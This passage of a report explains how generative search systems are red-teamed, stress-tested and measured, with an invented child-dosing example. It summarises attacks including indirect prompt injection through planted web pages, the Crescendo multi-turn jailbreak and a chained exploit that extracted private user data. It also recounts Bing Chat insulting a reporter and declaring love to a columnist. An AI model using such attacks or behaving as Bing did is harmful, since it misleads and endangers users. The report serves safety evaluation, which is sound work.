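# Red teaming, stress testing and risk measurement of generative search systems

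## How generative search works, and the difference between finding a failure and measuring its rate

A generative search system answers a question by searching the web and using a large language model to write a response from the pages it finds, usually with links to them. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which words come next. Microsoft launched such a system in February 2023 as the new Bing, which continues today as Copilot. Google's version, AI Overviews, uses a customised Gemini model alongside the company's older ranking systems, and Google says more than a billion people use it.

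Developers test generative search systems in two ways. Experts probe the system for weaknesses and collect examples of failure. This is called red teaming when the testers try to make the system fail, and stress testing when they put it to difficult but honest use. Separately, a measurement team runs a fixed set of prompts or simulated conversations through the system and calculates how often a defined failure occurs. Because people call both results failures, it is easy to mistake an example for a rate, or to take a low rate as proof that no examples exist.

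### From a question to an answer

Suppose a carer is looking after a three-year-old with a fever and asks an assistant how many millilitres of the child's fever syrup to give. The leaflet says 5 ml, but someone on a parents' forum recommended 10 ml, which was right for another brand at half the strength. The assistant politely answers 10 ml and links to the forum, and the child gets double the correct dose. This example and its numbers are invented, but it could happen without any unusual fault.

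In Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document last updated that April, the company sets out what happens between the question and the answer. Four things go to the language model together:

- the prompt, which is the text the user has typed;
- the recent history of the conversation;
- the metaprompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, such as an instruction to reply in the user's language;
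- the top search results.

The carer's prompt asks about millilitres. The history might include the child's age. The search results might be five pages, with the manufacturer's leaflet second and the forum thread third. The model writes a reply from all this, and the system attaches references so the user can open the source pages.

The search engine has therefore made an important selection before the model writes anything. Bing gives heavy weight to relevance, quality and credibility, and freshness when it ranks pages. These criteria can conflict. A recent forum thread that closely matches the carer's wording may look very relevant but be a poor source on medicines.

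The language model works alongside classifiers, smaller machine learning models that sort text into categories and flag what looks harmful. The new Bing applied them to search queries, chat prompts and generated responses. When a classifier flagged something, the system could withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results.

Microsoft has since added steps to this process. It renamed the product Copilot in Bing in November 2023, and Microsoft (2024) describes an extra step for ambiguous prompts, in which the language model fills in details before the search. In the Transparency Note for Copilot of 10 November 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), the prompt, the history and the standing instructions (now called the system message) first pass through several input classifiers. The system then determines whether the request needs material from the web and which of several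 language models should respond. If it judges that the carer's question doesn't need web material, the carer might get an answer that isn't based on any web page.

Other products search more than once. PPC Land, a trade publication on search marketing, reports that Google's AI Mode breaks one request into many related searches, a method Google calls query fan-out, and writes a single response from the results. In a search agent, the model decides when to search and what to search for, often over several rounds. Each additional search gives the system another chance to find the leaflet or the forum.

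### Where failures enter

The usual defence against invented answers is grounding, which means tying the answer to retrieved sources. In 2023 Microsoft called a response grounded if the information in its input sources supported its statements. The 10 ml answer is grounded by that definition because the assistant accurately repeats the figure in the forum post. Grounding doesn't test whether the sources are true, so a grounded answer can still be false.

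Microsoft's 2023 definition of a grounded response also counted the recent conversation as an input source. This is sensible when the user has mentioned a child's age, but it also seems to mean that a wrong figure from earlier in the chat could support the same wrong figure later. The 2026 note no longer defines a grounded response. It describes grounding as centring the response on high-ranking web content and adding citations. That explains what the system does but leaves open whether a given sentence has support.

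The carer can also get the wrong number from a good page. The system might misread the manufacturer's leaflet, for example by taking the figure from the row for six-year-olds, and then cite the leaflet for an answer it contradicts. Microsoft acknowledges in the 2026 note that responses may misrepresent content even when they draw on high-authority pages. Its early evaluations of the new Bing had found that unsupported statements in chat might be more common for some kinds of request, including calculations, financial figures, exact dates and prices. Working out a dose from a child's weight is also a calculation, although doses are not on that list.

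A citation can fail even when the answer is correct. The assistant might give the correct 5 ml dose but link to a page about fever that does not mention any dose. The carer comes to no harm this time, but cannot use the link to check the answer. Checking only whether the answer is true would miss this failure, and checking only whether the cited page supports the sentence would pass the forum answer.

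During the preview of the new Bing, Microsoft learned that very long chats could produce replies that were repetitive, unhelpful or inconsistent with the intended tone. It called this conversational drift and limited the number of turns in a session. Testers will not see this drift if they ask only one question per session.

In all these cases the user wants a correct answer. Other users might want help with something harmful, such as how much of the syrup would keep a child asleep through a long flight. A faithful answer from an accurate page may then be the failure, and the safeguards that matter are the classifiers and the system message. These are less suited to the carer's problem. Microsoft listed inaccurate information among the content it hoped to reduce with them, but a classifier given only a polite sentence containing "10 ml" would need the leaflet to check the dose. Someone can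 also plant instructions in a web page so that the model follows them as if they came from the user, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

Most of these failures arise from the product as a whole. A team that tests the language model without search will never encounter the forum post. Microsoft's AI Red Team described its methods in an August 2023 post, which says that its scope covered the entire Bing Chat search experience, for a similar reason. Other testers had probed the underlying GPT-4 model earlier.

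### Microsoft's definition, 2023 to 2026

The April 2023 document defines "red team testing and stress-testing" in a single glossary entry, as techniques that experts use to assess a system's limitations and vulnerabilities and to test whether planned safeguards work. Microsoft wrote that both serve to identify potential harms and are "distinct from systematic measurement of harms". It explained a few pages later that testers can find particular instances of harm, but users will have millions of different kinds of conversations with the product, and harmful content within a long conversation is hard to identify.

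By February 2024 the company had replaced "harms" with "risks" and otherwise left the entry alone. The note of 10 November 2026 changes more. The entry is now for red teaming only, and stress-testing has disappeared from it. In its place Microsoft writes that the testing includes "testers adopting both benign and adversarial personas". The boundary survives, since red teaming is still distinct from systematic measurement of risks. (The November date is that of the current revision. The personas wording was already in the note by May 2026.)

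Testing practice probably did not change much. The AI Red Team's 2023 post already described testing the new Bing both for what a malicious adversary could do with it and for what it might produce for regular users. The Bing document of the same year treated non-adversarial stress-testers as a separate group. The change by 2026 looks mostly like a merger of labels, though not a uniform one. Microsoft's application card for Microsoft 365 Copilot, a sister product, defines red team testing without mentioning stress-testing or personas. In the 2026 note, "red teaming" covers a tester playing the worried carer as well as one playing a saboteur, while the narrower sense covers only the saboteur.

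In its guide *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, Microsoft asks teams that build products on LLMs to state in their reports that red teaming does not replace systematic measurement. It also warns against treating specific examples as a measure of how widespread a harm is.

### Existence claims and rate claims

"The assistant can tell a carer to give double the dose" is an existence claim, so one verified transcript proves it. For the syrup, verification means confirming that the exchange is genuine, that it comes from the version of the product in question, and that 10 ml is wrong for this bottle. After that, further transcripts add nothing to the claim, although they may help an engineer find the cause. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research, describes much red teaming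 as a kind of "existence proof" that reveals unknown problems without trying to quantify them.

The opposite claim, that the system cannot give the wrong dose, is far harder to establish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies the asymmetry. Let ε be the chance that the checking procedure confirms a failure the system cannot produce. A reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable of it by 1/ε, so if the checking goes wrong one time in a hundred, the odds rise a hundredfold. A clean test multiplies them by only about 1, because a system with a rare fault would most likely have passed too. Kaur states this for any number of prompts. That is a little strong for a fixed failure rate, since enough prompts would eventually expose the failure, but it holds as long as the failure is rare relative to the size of the test.

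"The assistant gives the wrong dose in 1% of cases" is a different sort of claim, and a single failure can be evidence against it. Suppose a team wants to know whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%, runs 520 prompts and sees exactly one failure. The team would expect about five failures at a rate of 1% and two or three at 0.5%, so seeing only one favors the lower rate, by a factor of nearly seven on Kaur's figures. The transcript of that failure proves that the assistant can give a double dose, but the full set of 520 answers suggests that it does so less often than the team feared.

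Measuring a failure's rate requires several things that showing it exists does not. The first is a definition of the failure that someone could apply to thousands of answers. For the syrup, the definition has to specify whether 5.5 ml counts as a failure, and whether the right figure does if the answer doesn't warn the reader to check the strength on the bottle. The definition also has to capture what people care about. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining unsafe output as any response containing the word "hibiscus", which would be precise but useless. They found a similar problem in an existing study of attacks on chatbots. Of ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly lead to a breach of OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high rate of "success" on such prompts is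 therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

The team must also fix the number of attempts per case, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose the carer's question yields the double dose once in a hundred tries. A tester who asks it once has a 1% chance of recording a failure. A tester who asks the same system 392 times, and counts the question as failed if any answer is wrong, has a 98% chance. The number 392 comes from a real case that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, in which researchers compared a method with 392 tries per prompt against a rival with one.

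A person or another language model then has to judge the answers. A pharmacist with the leaflet at hand will mark the carer's answer differently from a model that checks only whether the cited forum post contains the figure. Kaur concludes that, in general, a harm rate depends on more than the model. Changing the procedure for eliciting failures, the scoring rule, the assumed threat or the sampling can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

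Two rates are common in this field. In the documentation for its developer evaluation tools, Microsoft defines the defect rate for harmful content as the percentage of instances in a test dataset that exceed a severity threshold. Customers can adjust the threshold, so two teams can report different defect rates for identical answers. For its automated red-teaming tool, Microsoft defines the second rate, the attack success rate, as the percentage of all attacks that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues object that this name is misleading, because published figures generally give the share of attack goals met. The two percentages can differ widely. If a test makes fifty attempts at each of ten goals and succeeds once on each of six goals, 1.2% of the attempts have succeeded but 60% of the goals have been met.

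Finally, a failure rate depends on the population of cases it is measured over. Suppose that one in fifty questions about children's doses brings the bad forum post into the search results, and that the assistant repeats the post half of the time. Its susceptibility, the chance of an unsafe answer once the bad page has reached it, is 50%. Among all questions about children's doses, the forum's error appears in 1% of answers. If such questions make up one in a thousand of everything that people ask, the prevalence of this error across all answers in real use is one in 100,000. These figures all describe the same assistant on the same day, and any of them could appear in a headline. An automated attack run would supply none of the figures for real use, because such runs represent only an adversarial population, as Microsoft cautions about its own tool.

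## Expert red teaming before release

A red team looks for failures, such as an assistant doubling a child's dose, so that the developer can then measure how often they happen. The name comes from Cold War exercises in which a red team played the Soviet side against an American blue team. Computer security specialists later borrowed it for people who attack their own employer's systems to find weak points. Microsoft's AI Red Team began in 2018 as a group of such specialists. It has since taken on a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, and it works separately from the people who build the products, according to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (2024), an article on Microsoft's news site.

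### Planning the exercise

The plan specifies the product and version to test and the harm the testers are looking for. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's team. They advise starting from the harm and working backwards to its possible causes, because a team that starts from a favourite attack may end up with a clever one that harms nobody. For the search assistant, the harm might be that a carer gives a child the wrong dose of medicine. The cause could be a forum post about another brand, a misread leaflet, a wrong figure left over from earlier in the chat, or a page that someone planted deliberately.

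The team also needs a threat model, a description of who might cause the harm and how. Microsoft's team divides each case into the system, the actor, the methods the actor uses, the weakness that lets them work, and the impact. The actor doesn't have to be hostile. In the syrup case, the actor is a tired parent, the method is an ordinary question, and the weakness is that the assistant relies on a page about a different bottle. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a well-meaning user comes across it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, even if the words are identical.

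In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) suggest starting each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Testers can use the answer, along with what they know about the model's abilities, to shorten the list of things to try. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testers waste their time hiding instructions in an encoding that a small model can't read.

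The choice of testers strongly affects which problems are found. In its planning guide, Microsoft asks for people with security experience, ordinary users not involved in building the product, and medical experts if the product is meant for health care. OpenAI has brought in outsiders for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, partly for their knowledge and partly because people are more likely to trust an outside assessment. Microsoft has also moved toward outside testing, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* announces an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities.

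Time matters as much as expertise. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six public cases of red teaming, including Bing Chat. Where organisers used crowdworkers or visitors to a live event, testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was quick to produce. A tester with half an hour is poorly placed to find a dosing error, which requires having the medicine's leaflet and thinking to check it.

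### From the first probe to the handover

Microsoft's guide recommends starting with an open-ended round in which testers write down anything that looks wrong, rather than looking for predefined harms. The team then turns these notes into a list of harms with definitions and examples. In later rounds, testers work through the list and add to it.

Suppose a pharmacist on the team plays the carer. She asks when a fever needs a doctor, mentions that the child is three, then asks how many millilitres of the syrup to give. The assistant correctly answers 5 ml. She tries dozens of other wordings. When she words the last question as a worried parent might on a forum, the assistant answers 10 ml and links to a forum thread.

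She spreads the questions over several turns because an earlier remark can change a later answer. Attackers use this too, for example in Crescendo, a technique that approaches a forbidden request in small steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues list it among several simple methods that get past the safeguards of many models. They found that such manual methods often work as well as attacks that need heavy computation and full access to the model.

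The pharmacist now has to write the finding down so that somebody else can use it. Microsoft's guide lists the date, the input, the output and a unique identifier for the exchange. Ahmad and colleagues add the category of harm, a risk level and the reasons for choosing that level. This would do for a plain chatbot. A search product also needs a record of the pages it retrieved, since the same question may bring up different ones tomorrow. Ahmad and colleagues expect documentation to change for a related reason, as models hold longer conversations and call on other systems. For the invented finding, a usable record might look like this:

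| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Pre-release build, with search and filters on, through the normal chat window |
| Conversation | All three of the tester's messages and all three replies, word for word |
| Pages retrieved | Forum thread, manufacturer's leaflet, three general pages on fever |
| Wrong statement | 10 ml, with a link to the forum thread |
| Correct statement | 5 ml, from the leaflet for this strength |
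| Repeats | 10 new sessions, 3 double doses |
| Severity | High, because a carer would probably give the same dose again overnight |

The pharmacist sends her three messages again in ten new sessions because the assistant's answers vary. In traditional security testing, as Microsoft points out in its 2023 post on AI red teaming, the same tool used on the same input generally gives the same result. Each session has to be new because a wrong figure in the history from one attempt could influence the next. The assistant gives her the double dose three times.

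Some failures show up only when testers run the same prompt many times. In one of Microsoft's published cases, testers checked whether an image generator followed gender stereotypes when a prompt mentioned a secretary and a boss without giving their sex. A single picture of a male boss would not have shown a bias, so they ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

Grading severity calls for judgement, and Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft are wary of leaving it to a machine. They report that a language model can recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content well enough but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where they have asked experts to assess the risk.

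The red team then passes the finding on. At Microsoft it only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. In between, according to Ray, a separate measurement team evaluates how serious a threat the issue might be. At OpenAI, staff first check whether an existing policy covers the example. If none does, they have to write one or change what they want the model to do. An existing policy would easily cover the double dose, but it might not cover an answer that gives the right dose and omits a warning.

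Developers can also build a larger test from a good finding. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from its red teamers, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used a classifier to check that the system refused or rewrote the ones that broke policy. According to the technology news site IT Brief Australia, Microsoft has since released RAMPART, a tool that turns red-team findings into repeatable tests. Once the product team has made a fix, the testers try again. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of testing and fixing, partly because a fix can create a new problem. For example, an assistant that refuses every question about doses will no longer repeat the forum post, but the carer may go and read the forum instead.

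### Bing, from the bare model to the finished product

According to Microsoft's 2023 account, work to prepare the new Bing began in late summer 2022 with GPT-4, the OpenAI model that would power the search engine. Testers from both companies examined the model without additional safeguards. They tried to make it produce harmful responses, looked for ways to misuse it, and noted what it could and could not do.

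The starting date is uncertain. According to a case study by the Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry body to which Microsoft belongs, Microsoft became aware of GPT-4 only in October 2022 and then assembled experts from across the company to experiment with it. The two accounts may describe different groups. By either account, the testing started months before Bing's launch in February 2023.

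OpenAI also ran its own programme, hiring about 50 academics and other experts who spent six months trying to break GPT-4, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI's red team* (2023). One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He had connected the model to plug-ins that fed it scientific papers, so some of the testing before release already covered more than the model alone.

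Microsoft then had a multidisciplinary team test the application, with what the company calls numerous rounds of red teaming on the new Bing features before the limited preview. Other testers tried the features without hostile intent. In its 2023 post, Microsoft puts the effort at dozens of experts and hundreds of hours. If that means about 30 people and 300 to 600 hours in total, each expert spent 10 to 20 hours on average. That is enough to find many problems, but it is little compared with the millions of different conversations Microsoft expected users to have. After release, testers from different regions and backgrounds continued the red teaming, and Bing added their findings to the datasets it used to improve the system.

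Testing the model alone reveals different things from testing the finished product. If the product refuses to explain how to sedate a child for a long flight, a tester can't easily tell whether the model declined or a classifier stopped the request. She can tell when the safeguards are off, and this matters because anyone who gets round the classifier will have only the model's own training left to overcome. Model-level testing also comes early enough to influence the model, and it helps a company decide which applications the model would suit.

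Testing the model without search can expose an error that the finished product hides. Suppose the model learned the incorrect 10 ml figure in training. When the search retrieves the leaflet, the assistant may well answer 5 ml, and a tester who uses only the full product sees nothing wrong. The error appears when the system answers without searching.

Application-level testing is the only way to find failures that depend on how the parts fit together, like the one with the forum post. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation that combined several weaknesses, none of which would have mattered much in a model on its own. The testers used prompts in a language with little training data to learn which internal functions a system had. They then used hidden instructions to make the system write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

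Some security flaws lie outside the model. The same paper cites external research on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot in which an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from the lengths of their tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds its text. The remedy was to send the data more securely, and safety training would not have helped.

A team that tests before release has to accept some mismatch between what it tests and what people will use. Ahmad and colleagues note that findings from an early model may be obsolete once the safeguards are in place, and that a late pre-release version may still lack the monitoring and enforcement that protect the live product. Testing the live product avoids this mismatch, but by then people are already using it.

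Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want a wider scope than either level. Their macro-level red teaming covers a system from the first idea to its retirement, and examines the reasons for building it as well as the result. For the syrup, this would mean asking during design whether the assistant should state a dose or only show the manufacturer's leaflet. A team that receives a finished product shortly before launch can report the double dose, but it is badly placed to reopen that decision.

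### What "3 of 10" describes

The pharmacist reported that the assistant gave a double dose in 3 of 10 repeats. This doesn't show that 30% of carers will get the wrong answer, though a manager who reads the report quickly may conclude that it does.

The pharmacist chose this prompt because it had already failed. She tried dozens of wordings that afternoon and repeated only the one that went wrong, so the ten repeats leave out all the wordings that the assistant handled well. (She is right to leave the original failure out of the count too. Reporting 4 of 11 would include the very result that made her pick the prompt.)

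The prompt's wording also resembles the title of the forum thread, so the assistant retrieves the thread unusually often. Suppose she finds that it retrieved the thread in six of the ten sessions and repeated the thread's figure in three of those six. The assistant then goes wrong half of the time when it retrieves the bad page, as in the earlier example. Because this wording brings up the thread so often, the failure rate can be 30% on this prompt but only 1% across all questions about children's doses. She can't tell from ten repeats how many carers would phrase the question this way.

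Even for this one prompt, ten sessions give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If three of the ten fail, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. This calculation assumes that the sessions are independent and that the system does not change between them. For a search product, the second assumption may fail as soon as the search results change.

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team that has found a harmful response may not know how likely the same prompt, or a similar one, is to produce the harm again. It has little insight into why the prompt worked, and people may disagree about whether the response is harmful. For the syrup, the leaflet settles whether the dose is wrong, and repeating the prompt gives some indication of how often it produces the error. It is harder to tell how often similar prompts would. The pharmacist can make some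 progress by changing one detail at a time, such as the brand, the child's age or the phrasing, although she is still choosing which prompts to test. If the error disappears whenever the question stops resembling the thread's title, an engineer has a good clue about the cause.

The figure is useful for checking a fix. If the assistant fails on this prompt 30% of the time, it would pass ten sessions in a row by luck only about 3% of the time, so ten clean sessions after the fix are fairly good evidence that it worked for this prompt. If the true rate was only 10%, an unrepaired assistant would still pass all ten about 35% of the time, so the team would do better to run fifty. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite this as a benefit of automation, since PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming tool, lets a team repeat tests more times than anyone could by hand and estimate how likely a particular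 failure is.

### Red teaming as reassurance

Critics of red teaming mostly accept that it finds real problems, but they object to companies and governments presenting it as proof of safety when nobody has agreed on what it involves.

Feffer and colleagues make this argument in the most detail. In the six exercises they examined, the goals ranged from a specific national security risk to anything "harmful", and the testers from invited specialists to other language models. Organisers published examples of their findings for only three exercises, not including Bing Chat's. Developers often didn't give details of how they had fixed the problems, which made it hard to tell whether they had. All six exercises uncovered risky behaviour, but none led the developers to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company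 says only that it has done the exercise.

It would not be fair to read too much into the missing cancellations.

Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching news stories and public reports, which favours models that companies went on to release. If a red team had persuaded a company to drop a product, there might have been no public record of it. The researchers also acknowledge that they could see only what companies had disclosed. Still, they give a reason to expect few cancellations. An internal team may hesitate to recommend one because of conflicting interests, and an external team usually has no power to enforce its recommendation.

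Majumdar and colleagues regard red teaming as merely "performative" unless a company tracks each issue, ranks it, fixes it and checks that the fix has caused no new problems. They also think the field pays too much attention to the flaws of individual models. Their position paper offers no new data on how often companies fail to follow up. The Bing work seems to avoid part of this criticism, since it covered the whole product and Microsoft says the findings shaped its measurements and safeguards, though outsiders have only the company's own account of that influence.

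Defenders of red teaming usually reply that it is meant for discovery, so it makes little sense to fault it for failing to certify anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues separate it from safety benchmarking, which other teams at Microsoft carry out on fixed datasets. A benchmark can only test for harms that somebody has already thought of, while red teaming can find new ones. OpenAI's testers, for example, found that GPT-4o's speech feature sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked, and the company then built safeguards and tests for this. Feffer and colleagues also see value in such work, since in every case they studied, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

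This answers the complaint about loose structure quite well. A pharmacist who had to follow a script might never have tried the wording that failed. The same argument does less to excuse thin reporting, because a team can explore freely and still publish what it tried, what it found and what the developer changed. Some details could help attackers, but the number of people and hours and the subjects covered or skipped rarely would. Microsoft published the approximate number of experts and hours for Bing, but a reader can't tell from those figures whether anyone checked a medicine dose. Ahmad and colleagues, whose company relies on red teaming, say the practice needs thresholds set by outsiders and clear accountability for the risks it uncovers.

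### When a red team finds nothing

If the report had contained no dosing errors, the simplest explanation might be that nobody asked about doses. Another is that a tester asked, saw a polite answer with a link, and moved on without opening the leaflet, so the error was never logged. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, since people need more and more knowledge to judge the answers of more capable models.

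A careful tester can also miss a failure by chance. If a prompt produces a failure once in a hundred attempts, ten repeats will show no failure about 90% of the time. For deliberate attacks, Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They conclude that developers should aim to make attacks expensive, as in other areas of computer security, rather than expect to rule them out.

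A report that lists no serious errors is still informative if it describes how the team looked for them. For example, three pharmacists might spend a week testing the finished product on children's medicines, trying several hundred wordings, repeating the doubtful ones and checking every answer against the leaflet. They would probably notice an error that appeared in a large share of such conversations. If they found no dosing errors, the developer could reasonably conclude that such errors are hard to find by those methods in that version. The developer could conclude much less from a report that contained only the words "no critical issues". Feffer and colleagues therefore want teams to name the important risks they knowingly left untested.

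The conclusion also goes out of date quickly. Developers may change the model, the standing instructions or the filters after the testers have finished, and changes to the web alter a search product even when its developer does nothing. If the parent posts the 10 ml advice a week after the exercise ends, the pharmacists could not have found it.

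## Stress testing with ordinary questions, and what public launches added

The pharmacist was stress testing when she played the carer, because she asked as an honest user would and wanted only a correct dose. Microsoft did not list the questions its stress-testers asked the new Bing, but Google has described the kinds of question that give its systems trouble.

### Why ordinary questions can be hard

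Some questions contain a false assumption. A carer who asks how soon she can give a child the fifth dose of the day has assumed that five doses are allowed. The search looks for pages that match her wording and the model answers the question as she put it, so both steps can leave the false assumption uncorrected. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives a milder example of the effect of framing, in which AI Mode may answer "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" differently. A stress tester can ask both versions and check whether the facts change as well as the emphasis.

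For other questions, the web has little reliable material, a gap Google calls a data void. If the only page about a local herbal fever remedy belongs to the shop that sells it, the search will still return that page, so the system needs a way to determine whether to answer at all. *A new way to search with generative AI* (Venkatachary, 2023) described this problem in Google's Search Generative Experience (SGE), the forerunner of AI Overviews. Google intended SGE to give no generated answer on such topics.

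Satire can fill a data void. Few serious pages discuss how much coffee a toddler needs, but a comedy site might well give a figure. The ranking system may score that page as an excellent match, and the model then has to detect the satire from the text alone.

Recent events are difficult for generative search because pages from before and after an event can both rank highly. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* describes a Bing response which claimed that the quarterback Patrick Mahomes had won one Super Bowl and also that he had won two. He had won his second the night before. Google's March 2025 document warned that AI Overviews might not appear for current events. The May edition, *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025), omits that warning. Google may have become more confident, or the change may just be editorial.

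Exact prices and dates are difficult for another reason. The figure must be in the text that the system passes to the model, and a summary of a long page can easily omit it. Microsoft's early list of requests that seemed more likely to produce ungrounded answers included exact prices, dates, and financial information such as company earnings. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* (2023) that it planned to send the model four times as much grounding data for questions about, for example, numbers in financial reports. This suggests that the model had often lacked the right passage.

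Microsoft's list also included calculations. The difficulty here is in writing the answer, even when the model has all the right figures. The carer might ask what three bottles of syrup cost at £4.35 each. The correct answer, £13.05, appears on no page, so a strict evaluator could mark it as ungrounded. Some of the pattern Microsoft saw may therefore come from how its evaluators defined support, though the company did not give enough detail to tell.

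A less common language can weaken both the search and the classifiers. If the carer asks in Welsh, the search has fewer pages to choose from, the manufacturer's leaflet may not be among them, and the classifiers may have been trained on less Welsh text. Testers can ask for the same dose in several languages and compare the numbers. Microsoft gave people in more than 169 countries access to the Bing preview, but its account of the first week contains no findings by language.

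Long conversations test how the system uses earlier questions and answers. Google's example is a user who compares cats and dogs and then asks "Which one lives longer?" AI Mode should treat the question as still being about cats and dogs. After several follow-ups it may lose the context, or carry it into a question that the user meant to be separate. A carer who has been asking about medicine for a three-year-old and then asks about his eight-year-old brother might get the younger child's dose.

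Stress testers also have to notice when an answer is wrong. Venkatachary reports, without giving figures, that SGE made more mistakes when Google let the models write in a fluid, human-sounding way, and that human evaluators trusted such answers more and caught fewer of their errors. Google made SGE less conversational as a result. These findings would also be a good reason for testers to check a fluent answer about syrup against the leaflet.

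### Bing Chat in long conversations

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group. Within days, some of these users had problems in long chats. The chatbot insulted Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien's appearance and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023).

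The best-known case is a conversation of more than two hours that the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). The chatbot's replies included repeated declarations of love and claims that he was unhappily married. When he changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, he got sensible advice with links, followed by another declaration of love that a tester who scored only the advice would have missed.

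Roose wasn't quite an ordinary user, since he says he pushed the system in ways he thought might test its limits, including asking it to imagine a "shadow self" with dark desires. A filter apparently deleted one message about deadly viruses and nuclear codes just after it appeared, but the declarations of love got through. A classifier that checks single messages for dangerous content may not flag "I'm in love with you", which is more clearly a problem in the context of the whole conversation.

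In its account of the first week, Microsoft said the trouble occurred in sessions of 15 or more questions. It explained that a long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model could reflect the tone of the user's messages. The company thought most people wouldn't encounter the second problem because it took a lot of prompting.

On 17 February, Microsoft limited chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

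The preview group had reached a million people, so even at one conversation each, that 1% would be about 10,000 long conversations. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the strange exchanges were "literally a handful of examples", but he was presumably counting the cases that had come to Microsoft's attention. Nobody outside the company can tell from these figures how many of the long conversations went wrong.

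### Could Microsoft have found it earlier?

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". A few days later, Microsoft made a weaker claim in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, writing that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions and that it was running the preview to find unusual uses. Jordi Ribas, who led Bing, said in Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* that the company had learned more from two weeks with real users than from several months in the lab.

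Scott's version is hard to accept. One employee could have asked Bing 30 questions in a row in an afternoon, and long sessions are an obvious thing to try on a product that remembers earlier messages. Microsoft seems to have lacked a reason to try them. Mehdi said that the company did not expect people to have hours-long conversations about personal matters, and the first-week post described "social entertainment" as a use of chat that Microsoft had not fully foreseen. The preview revealed a kind of use that was missing from the testers' list, and they could then test it without the public.

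Microsoft may also have had an earlier warning. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reported that a user in India had posted hostile replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney on the company's support forum on 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch. Fortune, which published the article, could not confirm that the replies were genuine. Microsoft did confirm that it had begun testing a chat feature code-named Sydney, based on earlier models, in India in late 2020, and said that the lessons from those tests had informed the new preview.

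If the replies were genuine, they suggest that Microsoft could have learned about the problem before February. They came from public use, though, so they don't show that a laboratory would have found it. Ben Schmidt, the data scientist who drew attention to the forum post, thought the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on. A public test is of little use if users' reports don't reach someone who can recognise the failure.

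Others doubted that Microsoft had tested enough in general. The Decoder's *Microsoft explains how it's Red Teaming GPT-4 and other AI models* called it odd for the company to present Bing Chat as an example of extensive red teaming, and mentioned reports that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching too soon. A visible failure alone doesn't prove that testing was inadequate, because a thorough team can miss things too. But long conversations weren't an obscure use of the product, so the criticism is more persuasive than it would be if a single strange question had caused the failure.

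### The effect of the turn limit

The limit on turns per session kept most users away from the conditions in which the failure appeared, but it also prevented useful long chats, and people complained. Microsoft raised the limit to 6 turns within a week. It raised it again to 10 in March, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*, and users had reported a limit of 20 by the end of the month, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

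A limit of twenty turns is above the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first described trouble, so the limit alone could no longer prevent such sessions. Microsoft must have been relying on other changes or accepting some of the risk. Ribas had said the limits would rise as Microsoft improved the model's grounding and tone, but the February posts don't include a rate of bad replies before or after any change. Even the strictest limit would not have helped the carer, because she got the double dose on her third turn.

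### AI Overviews and the question about rocks

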